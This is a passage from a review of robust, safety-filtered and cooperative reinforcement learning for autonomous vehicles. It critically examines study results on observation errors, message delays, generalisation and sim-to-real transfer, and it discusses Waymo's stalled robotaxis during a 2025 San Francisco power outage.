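| Simple controller, no filter | 140 | 148.4 → 144.7 | 145 | 74.1 → 74.3 |
| Fixed rules with robust controller | 8 | 120.9 → 110.6 | not tested | not tested |

There were no collisions with or without the worst-case estimate. The estimate raised the return at the intersection by 3% to 4%, even with accurate observations, so robustness did not reduce average performance there. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the estimate helps at intersections because small differences can determine whether a car should pass ahead or give way. It did not raise the return on the highway, which they attribute to needless caution.

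These differences are small enough that they may be due to chance. On the highway, both versions scored 2% to 3% higher with wrong observations than with accurate ones, probably by chance, since errors are unlikely to have helped. The same version did better in all four intersection tests, but these tests appear to use only one trained model of each version, so a single lucky training run could explain the whole gap.

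The choice of controller mattered far more. The simple controller with a filter uses the method from the 2022 study of connected cars. Here its filter nearly eliminated crashes but cut the return at the intersection by more than half. Safe-RMM's controller plans with the barrier condition from the start, so its actions need no later correction, and it achieved a higher return than the unfiltered cars. It also steers more accurately, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better steering from that of planning with the barrier condition.

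A robust controller was not enough either. With fixed rules for who goes first, cars still crashed in 8 of 200 episodes, and wrong observations lowered their return by 6% to 13%. Zhang and colleagues did not test Safe-RMM with an ordinary barrier condition, so it is unknown how much the extra margin for errors contributes. The training scenario also included red-light runners, so they test learned skill more than the ability to handle surprises.

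### Late messages on tenth-scale cars

Several of the same researchers later studied message delays. In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) measured how long messages took to travel between one-tenth-scale cars, then trained policies in CARLA with delayed information about neighbouring vehicles. One version of the training delays every message by the same number of time steps, while the other varies the delay at random between 0 and 5 steps.

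The system keeps Safe-RMM's worst-case network and adds a filter that uses wider safety margins for outdated positions. The reward includes a penalty for each correction the filter makes. If the filter finds no safe action, the car makes an emergency stop. The low-level controller is either predictive or a PID controller, which reacts to current and past errors without planning ahead.

The trained policies drove the real cars on a three-lane track and a two-lane oval without further learning. Each cell gives the time in seconds, followed by the number of collisions.

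| Version | Three lanes, no obstacles | Three lanes, two obstacles | Oval, no obstacles | Oval, two obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied delay, predictive | 33.1 / 0 | 34.5 / 0 | 47.5 / 0 | 50.2 / 0 |
| Varied delay, PID | 34.2 / 0 | 36.1 / 0 | 48.1 / 0 | 51.6 / 0 |
| Fixed delay, PID | 34.8 / 0 | 36.8 / 0 | 48.9 / 0 | 52.4 / 0 |
| No messages, PID | 36.7 / 0 | 39.5 / 1 | 54.8 / 0 | 57.1 / 1 |
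| No filter, PID | 36.8 / 1 | 38.0 / 3 | 51.3 / 1 | 53.1 / 3 |
| Safe-RMM, predictive | 34.5 / 0 | 36.1 / 2 | 50.2 / 0 | 53.0 / 2 |
| Random noise in training | 36.5 / 2 | 39.2 / 5 | 52.0 / 2 | 59.0 / 5 |

With two obstacles on the three-lane track, the PID version trained for varied delays took 36.1 seconds with messages and 39.5 seconds without them. Across both tracks and all obstacle settings, driving without messages took 7% to 14% longer. Messages therefore saved time for a car that already had robust training and a filter.

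In Smith and colleagues' table, the PID version with a filter was faster than the matching version without one in all six settings, by 1.5 to 3.2 seconds. They write that the version without a filter finished some scenarios faster, though it drove erratically and took risks, but this is true only in comparison with weaker versions, such as the one without messages when there were two obstacles. On these tracks, the filter prevented collisions without slowing the cars.

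Messages also reduced the share of actions that the filter changed in dense traffic, from 18.7% to 11.4%. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the policy making steadier decisions when it has its neighbours' positions and speeds. This is direct evidence that coordination can reduce how often a robust method has to intervene. However, the percentages don't distinguish corrections that prevented a crash from corrections that only caused delay.

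The collision counts are weaker evidence than the times appear to be, because Smith and colleagues don't report the number of runs for each entry. The difference between one collision without messages and none with them could easily be due to chance. The tracks had obstacles but no human drivers.

Delays on the test network were also short, at 10 to 20 milliseconds, whereas Smith and colleagues estimate 50 to 200 milliseconds for production networks because of congestion, handovers between transmitters and security checks. In the tests, the interval between messages added more delay than the network did. The cars sent messages five times a second, so just before a new one arrived, the latest information was more than 200 milliseconds old.

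### Does preparing for varied delays lower performance?

Smith and colleagues also compared the versions on a simulated highway, in 50 test episodes each. Here the return measures efficiency.

| Version | Delay (steps) | Collisions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 1 | 0 | 120.23 |
| Predictive | 2 | 2 | 125.18 |
| Predictive | 5 | 1 | 161.90 |
| Predictive | varied, 0 to 5 | 0 | 139.71 |
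| PID | 2 | 2 | 129.52 |
| PID | varied, 0 to 5 | 0 | 124.18 |
| Random noise in training | 2 | 10 | 95.07 |
| Safe-RMM | 2 | 15 | 75.65 |
| No filter | 2 | 42 | 28.84 |
| No filter, no robust training | 2 | 45 | 25.26 |

The policy for varied delays scored 139.71 without a collision, and the policy for a fixed delay of five steps scored 161.90 with one collision. Smith and colleagues see this as a trade-off, because a policy that has to cope with many delays gives up some of the efficiency that a policy can gain by specialising in one known delay. On that reading, robustness reduced the score by about 14%.

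But the other fixed delays don't fit this explanation. The return rose from 120.23 to 161.90 as the delay grew from one step to five. Older information can't improve the best possible policy, because a car with fresh messages could store them and act on them four steps later. The policy for a one-step delay must therefore have fallen well short of its optimum, by more than the return supposedly lost to robustness. Compared with the policy for a fixed two-step delay, the policy for varied delays had a 12% higher return with the predictive controller and a 4% lower return with the PID controller.

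The table gives each policy's result only for the kind of delay it trained with. A proper comparison would test all the policies under the same delays. The difference between no collisions and one or two in 50 episodes is also too small to show that varied training is safer.

Safe-RMM, which had no collisions in its own highway tests when positions were wrong, had 15 collisions in 50 episodes when messages were two steps late. Training with random noise didn't prepare cars well for delays either, though Smith and colleagues don't make clear whether that version had a filter. Without the filter, cars crashed about as often whether or not they had robust training. The filter evidently provided most of the protection in this system, and the messages mainly helped the cars drive faster.

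### When shared safety rules spread an error

When cars rely on one another, one car's mistake can spread to the rest. If a car in a tight group misjudges a gap and swerves, the others may have to brake or change lanes, and each of those reactions affects someone else.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studied agents that learned together under limits on expected safety cost, using three sets of simulated tasks, one of them a driving simulator. Such agents rely on one another to stay within shared limits, which can make their behaviour more predictable and so easier to exploit. Deliberate errors in a few agents' observations raised the safety cost of the whole group, while the reward stayed normal or rose. A traffic operator who monitored only journey times might therefore miss the problem.

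The unaffected agents can compensate for some of the harm. Zhu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the extra safety cost at each step. This limit grows in proportion to the size of the errors and to the square of the number of affected agents, so it is nine times as high for errors in three cars as for the same errors in one. If real traffic follows a similar pattern, preventing a fault from reaching many cars at once matters more than making each error slightly smaller.

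The attacker in these experiments has full knowledge of the policies, so ordinary faults should do less damage. Zhu and colleagues tested only agents trained with safety limits, so their results don't show whether agents without such limits would have been less vulnerable, or whether a filter on each car would have contained the errors. As a defence, they suggest comparing predicted with observed safety cost during operation, alongside the reward, and training agents against errors that affect several of them at once.

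### Pessimism about the traffic itself

A car can also misjudge how traffic will develop even when the messages it receives are accurate. *Multi-agent Uncertainty-Aware Pessimistic Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by having each car learn a model of the traffic from experience. Because many models can fit limited data, the car prepares for the worst model in an uncertainty set, which contains every model consistent with the data.

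Cars within radio range share their recorded experience, so each has more data to learn from. In this method, messages therefore shrink the uncertainty set during training, whereas a message about an oncoming car shrinks it during a single turn. Wen and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the policies fall short of the best ones. One part of it is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar{\chi} \, I}{k H}}$$

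where I is the number of cars, k the number of training episodes and H their length. The symbol $\bar{\chi}$ stands for the smallest number of groups that cover all the cars, such that everyone in a group can communicate directly. With eight cars, it is 8 if nobody communicates and 1 if everyone can reach everyone else, so full communication cuts this part of the limit by a factor of about 2.8.

Another part of the limit doesn't shrink, however much the cars learn. At the paper's discount factor of 0.98, that part alone is thousands of times larger than the largest possible difference in return. The formula helps explain why sharing speeds up learning, but it doesn't guarantee good driving.

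In the experiments, eight connected cars and 4 to 12 simulated human drivers shared a 480-metre figure-of-eight track with an unsignalled crossing in the middle. Performance was measured by distance travelled. The pessimistic method learned faster than the other learning methods and outperformed most of them after 20 training episodes. It still performed worse than a conventional car-following program with built-in knowledge of traffic. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that pessimism may lower performance, but attribute the gap mainly to the quality of the data.

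The study did not test the same method without pessimism, which would show how the caution affects performance, and distance travelled is a poor indicator of collisions. Its tests of radio range are more useful. A longer range improved learning up to a point but helped little after that, while the amount of communication grew fivefold between 100 and 200 metres.

### How many cars can send messages?

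Most of these benefits require other cars with compatible radios, and in late 2026 few cars have them. In China, car makers delivered 344,000 new passenger cars with factory-fitted C-V2X, a cellular system for direct communication, between January and June. That was 4.03% of the market, according to the *National Business Daily* report *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026). A draft Chinese standard would make the equipment compulsory in new commercial buses and trucks from 25 months after the standard takes effect. An unnamed industry source told 范 that work on a wider compulsory standard has begun. Until now the standards have been voluntary, and some manufacturers have been reluctant to pay for a feature that attracts fewer buyers than a large screen.

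A Toyota engineer quoted by Traffic Technology Today counts 2.5 million equipped vehicles and about 3,000 roadside units in Europe. Another speaker at the same event said that nobody would be interested without a real business case. Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* reports that the company has built more than two million cars with its version for the European market. In critical situations, that system shows a dashboard warning, which is much less than the joint decisions about merging and crossing that researchers simulate.

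India's transport ministry has proposed requiring vehicle-to-vehicle communication in new vehicles from October 2028, Shivam reports in *What is V2V, India's connected vehicle system to make roads safer*. The vehicles would continuously broadcast their speed, position, acceleration and direction. The US Department of Transportation expects human drivers to share the road with automated vehicles for a long time, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*.

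In the invented left-turn example, a car that turns early only after a reliable message gains 3 points each time it receives one. If 4% of oncoming cars send such messages, its average score rises from 4 to 4.12. The gain in China would be smaller, because the 4% applies to new cars and most oncoming cars are older.

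## How do these methods fare in conditions they were not trained for?

Robust training, safety filters and coordination often work well in tests that resemble the conditions they were trained or designed for. Here, a disturbance is familiar if a method's training or design allowed for that kind of error, driver or road, even if the particular example did not appear in training. Any other disturbance is new. The table sorts some of the tests described so far on this basis.

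| Condition | Familiar disturbance | New disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong observations | Fan and colleagues, Wei and colleagues (learned attacks); Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues (wrong positions) | Keswani and Bhattacharyya (random sensor noise) |
| Changed vehicle dynamics | Ma and colleagues (disturbed steering and acceleration) | Ma and colleagues (limited steering, moved axles); Smith and colleagues (real model cars) |
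| Unusual behaviour by others | Nie and colleagues (aggressive vehicles); Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues (red-light runners) | Yan and Liu (cars that never react); Geles and colleagues (unfamiliar drone opponents) |
| Unfamiliar roads or traffic | Keswani and Bhattacharyya (unseen scenes from the same dataset) | *Balancing Progress and Safety* (new intersections); Keswani and Bhattacharyya (another dataset) |
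| Late or missing messages | Smith and colleagues (varied delays) | Zhang, Han and colleagues (messages switched off only for the test) |

### Why fresh examples prove little about new disturbances

Fresh examples show whether a policy has learned a general response or has merely memorised its training. How far that result carries over to the road depends on how much the road differs from the training. Let P be the probabilities of whole episodes in training and Q the probabilities on the road. The success rates differ by at most the total variation distance between them:

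$$\left| \text{success}(Q) - \text{success}(P) \right| \le D_{\text{TV}}(P, Q)$$

If 2% of episodes on the road contain a disturbance that never occurred in training and the rest resemble the training episodes, the success rate can fall by at most two percentage points. If every episode contains such a disturbance, the distance between the training and road distributions is 1, and the success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

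A defence against one disturbance may be useless against another. Suppose a car learns to average its last five distance readings because each has a random error of about 1 metre. The average is off by only about 0.45 metres. But if a knock shifts the sensor so that every reading is 3 metres too long, the average is too. Similarly, training with random noise did little to prepare Smith and colleagues' cars for late messages.

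Training against one kind of disturbance sometimes helps with another. The best robust policy in Ma and colleagues' 2019 tests was safer than the baseline on a changed vehicle, although it had trained only against disturbed controls. CARRL's high success rate under attack was measured against the sort of adversary it had trained with, so it doesn't show whether the training carries over to other conditions.

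### Disturbed starts and unfamiliar datasets

Whether a disturbance is new to a policy can also depend on how the policy learned. *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy with the algorithm SAC on traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. In each nine-second scene, the simulator replays the human driver's first second, then the policy drives while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. To test robustness, *V-Max* added random errors to that first second, so the policy could start away from the middle of its lane.

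This policy was compared with one that imitates human drivers and with PDM, a planner based on fixed rules. Success means the car does not collide, leave the road or run a red light.

| Driver | Normal start | Disturbed start |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 97.4% | 94.5% |
| Fixed rules | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Imitation | 84.6% | 35.2% |

Human drivers nearly always stay close to the centre of their lane, so the imitation policy had few examples of how to return to the centre. The reinforcement learner made and corrected its own steering mistakes during training, so its training probably included more situations like an off-centre start.

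It is uncertain how much the reinforcement learner's performance dropped. Its result under normal conditions matches the one for the full test set, whereas its result under disturbance comes from 294 scenes. It failed in about 16 of those, and about 8 failures would be expected at its normal rate. The imitation policy's drop is far too large for such differences to explain.

Charraut and colleagues also tried ReGentS, a method from another research group that alters a recorded road user's path to cause a collision. In the one case they illustrate, the policy swerved around that road user and returned to its lane. They give no success rate, and they note that the method doesn't apply to most scenes, for example when the car is waiting at a red light or has no other road users nearby.

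Their tests across the Waymo and nuPlan datasets provide firmer numbers.

| Training data | Success on Waymo scenes | Success on nuPlan scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 97.3% | 87.7% |
| nuPlan | 76.8% | 95.3% |
| Both | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The switch from nuPlan to Waymo scenes was the harder one, as in Keswani and Bhattacharyya's tests. Training on both datasets removed nearly all of the loss, though performance fell by about one percentage point on Waymo scenes. It did not fall on nuPlan.

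Crashes made up less than half of the extra failures. On Waymo scenes, the policy trained on nuPlan collided in 7.3% of episodes and left the road in 1.3%. The other failures, nearly 15% of all episodes, must have been red-light violations. A difference in how the two datasets record traffic lights might explain many of those violations, but the policy also collided about four times as often as the one trained on Waymo scenes. When the policy trained on Waymo was tested on nuPlan scenes, the collision rate did not rise.

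### New towns in rain and fog

In *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in one CARLA town at night, in heavy rain and dense fog. The policy gives less attention to road users it observes poorly, and training reduces random exploration when the situation is uncertain.

Uddin and colleagues' policy succeeded in 91.2% of episodes in the training town and in 100% in a town it had never driven in. An unfamiliar town should not be easier than the training town, so its routes were probably simpler or the tests few. Their conference slides do not include the number of episodes or training runs. The slides also list no collisions, road departures or timeouts in the training town, so the failures in 8.8% of episodes there are unexplained.

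In a third town, the policy reached 85.0% after a further step that adapted it to that town, so the test conditions were not entirely new. Removing this step lowered the driving score but left the reported collision rate at 0.006 per kilometre.

The results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar weather, because training included rain and fog and Uddin and colleagues report results only by town. A policy trained only in sunshine might do much worse in fog. Uddin and colleagues also found that giving progress more weight in the reward raised route completion by 2.1% but increased collisions by about a third, or 0.002 per kilometre.

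### From the simulator to model cars

Moving a policy onto a physical car changes the observations and the vehicle dynamics at once. In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) moved jointly trained policies onto model cars 22 centimetres long without further training. The policies had been trained only at an intersection, but the test track also had a highway loop and ramps.

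Researchers tested three trained policies in the original simulator, on physical cars, and in a digital twin, a more realistic simulation that reproduces imperfect sensors and motors.

| Setting | Collisions per 100 m | Average speed (m/s) | Distance driven at least partly outside the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.37 | 0.76 | 46% |
| Digital twin | 2.10 | 0.77 | 39% |
| Model cars | 4.49 | 0.73 | 41% |

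Each setting had 27 runs of 18 seconds with three cars, or about 1.1 kilometres of driving in total. The collision rates work out to roughly 4 collisions in the simulator, 24 in the digital twin and 48 on the model cars. The rate on the model cars was 12 times the simulator's, but some of that increase came from a change in the control system. The policy's commands moved the cars directly in the simulator, while a separate controller followed a planned path in the other two settings. The collision rate doubled from the digital twin to the model cars, which used the same controller.

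Average speed fell by only 6% in that last step, so the policies did not drive much more cautiously when sensing and control became less reliable. They had also driven poorly in the simulator, as shown by the time they spent outside their lanes. The gap may be wider in busier traffic, because Beerwerth and colleagues gave up trials with five cars after frequent collisions.

These policies had neither adversarial training nor a safety filter. Smith and colleagues' model cars had robust training, practice with delays, and a safety filter, and they avoided collisions on their own tracks. The cars and tracks differed too much for a direct comparison, but the results fit the view that a policy needs some preparation for the physical world.

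### Does harder training help in easier traffic?

One way to prepare a policy for unfamiliar conditions is to train it in denser traffic than it will usually encounter. In *Language-Driven Policy Distillation for Cooperative Driving in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained cooperating cars to merge from a ramp, using a large language model to demonstrate good decisions early in training. They used two road layouts and three traffic levels, then tested some policies at traffic levels they had not been trained on.

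| Trained on | Tested on | Layout 1: reward | Layout 1: collisions | Layout 2: reward | Layout 2: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | 80.4 | 0% | 75.2 | 0% |
| Medium | Easy | 69.3 | 0% | 61.6 | 2% |
| Hard | Easy | 62.7 | 2% | 46.2 | 13% |
| Medium | Medium | 56.9 | 4% | 36.0 | 19% |
| Hard | Medium | 51.2 | 7% | 70.8 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that policies trained on hard traffic outperform those trained on medium traffic, but their results depend on the layout. In medium traffic on the second layout, training on hard traffic nearly doubled the reward and eliminated collisions, with no visible drawback. On the first layout, it made the results slightly worse.

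In easy traffic, policies trained on hard traffic earned 22% and 39% less reward on the two layouts than policies trained on easy traffic, and they crashed more often.

In the second layout, the policy trained on hard traffic never crashed in medium traffic but crashed in 13% of easy episodes. It may have specialised in dense traffic, or chance may have played a large part, since each setting had only three training runs. The simulated human drivers in these tests followed fixed formulas, so the results don't show how either kind of training would work among real people.

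### Corrections that bring the car back

Harder training changes how a policy drives everywhere, including in traffic it already handled well. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, leave the original policy π unchanged and add a correction δ only when the car is in trouble:

$$\pi_r(s) = \pi(s) + g(s)\,\delta(s)$$

The switch g is 0 in states from which the original policy can stay safe indefinitely. It is 1 in states where the original policy would eventually fail but a correction can still bring the car back to a state the original policy can handle. Recovery is impossible in all other states, so training there would be wasted.

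Two neural networks, F and G, determine when the correction is active. F learns from complete drives to estimate whether the original policy will stay safe. G estimates whether the car can recover, and gives quicker recoveries a higher value. The correction starts when F drops below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and it stops when F rises above 0.9. The gap between the two thresholds for F keeps the correction from switching on and off at every small change.

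In one test scene, the car approaches a red light as another vehicle moves into its path from the side. Under the original policy, the car brakes and is hit, while under the edited policy it speeds up slightly in three short bursts and passes with about half a metre to spare. A simple rule to brake whenever the networks detect danger would have made this crash more likely. However, the other vehicle was repeating a recorded movement, whereas a real driver might have reacted to the car's acceleration.

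Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning that retrained the whole policy. A scenario is unsafe if the car collides or leaves the drivable area.

| Version | Originally unsafe scenarios repaired (of 244) | Originally safe scenarios that became unsafe (of 1,464) | Total unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | – | – | 244 |
| Edited policy | 117 | 13 | 140 |
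| Retrained policy | 111 | 593 | 726 |

Guan and Li report a 48% reduction in safety incidents, but this counts only the incidents that were eliminated. Including the 13 new failures, the total fell by 43%. In scenarios that were already safe, average driving scores, including efficiency, changed by less than half a point, so the protection had almost no effect on ordinary driving.

The correction was active in about 85 of those safe scenarios. The car otherwise drives exactly as before, so the 13 new failures must have come from these 85, and roughly one in seven unnecessary interventions caused harm. Better estimates of when the car is in trouble would therefore improve the method further.

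Retraining the whole policy fixed failures in almost as many scenarios but caused failures in two fifths of those that had been safe. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the retraining used only scenarios in which the original policy had failed. Including ordinary driving might have preserved more of the policy's skill, much as CARRL benefited from training without attacks.

Guan and Li also prove that the edited policy keeps the car safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in a state it can recover from. The proof assumes that those states are known exactly. On a real road, nobody knows in advance whether the car can recover from a new disturbance, and the networks may be wrong about states unlike those in their training data. The corrections were trained on earlier failures of the same policy, so these tests are closer to new examples of familiar dangers than to new kinds of danger.

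### What stopping cost in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Automated cars that are unsure what to do generally stop and ask for remote help, according to Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist quoted in The Independent's *Waymos blocked roads and caused chaos during San Francisco power outage*.

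Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road.

Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times in the area affected by San Francisco's December power outage, according to company data reported by The Voice of San Francisco. Just over 800 cars entered that area, so each stopped about twice on average. City officials said the stoppages lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

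The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, lists some of the consequences. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one caller was on hold for 53 minutes.

Stopping works as a fallback only if few cars need it at the same time. For example, if each of 800 cars asked for help once an hour and each request took one minute, about 13 assistants would be busy at any moment. If a power cut made every car ask once every five minutes, the fleet would need 160. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure", not an apparent fault in the cars' software.

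The stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent. Coordination within a fleet could help even if no other vehicles on the road had compatible radios.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" and has since begun sending its cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. This information works like the oncoming driver's message in the invented left-turn example.

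Waymo does not say in its account how it trained the software that made these decisions. The stoppages are therefore evidence about the problems that stopping as a fallback causes for the public, but they can't be attributed to robust or constrained reinforcement learning.

### Too cautious in one flood, too bold in another

Later incidents show why instructing the cars to be more or less careful in general would not have been enough. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It updated the software, but another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November, its cars stopped and blocked intersections during heavy rain in San Francisco, and Waymo paused service there (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). It's unclear whether the software update contributed to those stops.

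Also in November, California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). In that case, stopping sooner would presumably have been safer.

In ordinary traffic, the available crash figures are favourable. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo representative said that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. This is the company's own comparison, and it doesn't capture harm from blocked roads, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found both fewer serious crashes, by Waymo's data, and new burdens on emergency services.

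### How much can a crash-free test prove?

Most studies of robust driving have far less data than a commercial fleet, and many report no collisions at all. If a car crashes with probability p in each episode, the chance of n episodes in a row without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest crash rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

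If a test of n episodes has no crashes, the statistical "rule of three" puts the 95% upper limit on the true crash rate at about 3/n. Two of Yan and Liu's merging tests had 500 crash-free episodes each, so the true crash rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. A car that crashed on 0.6% of left turns would crash about once every 17 days if it made ten such turns a day. The limit is 1.5% for Safe-RMM's intersection tests, which had 200 crash-free episodes, and about 6% for Smith and colleagues' highway test with varied delays, which had 50.

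A developer would need to drive a car about 2.5 million kilometres without a police-reported crash to show with 95% confidence that it at least matches the American average of one such crash per 829,000 kilometres. By comparison, 500 left turns of 50 metres each cover only 25 kilometres.

Testing over a longer distance doesn't solve the problem of new disturbances, because the rule of three applies only to conditions like those in the test. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by the time of the power cut, which is enough to estimate how often they have ordinary crashes. But few of those miles can have been driven during a citywide blackout, so the total was little help in predicting what would happen in one.

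Additional test episodes can't make up for a small number of training runs. If one run in five produces a bad policy, a set of three runs will include no bad policies about half the time. V-Max, the merging study and the model-car tests each used three training runs. Replayed traffic also doesn't respond to the car, however many scenes are tested.

Fan and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Xu, Yao and colleagues each set up the attacks against their own defence, so these attacks may not expose weaknesses that the designers overlooked. An adversary built by an outside group, such as ReGentS, is a better test, but Charraut and colleagues illustrate only one case, which is not enough to estimate a failure rate.
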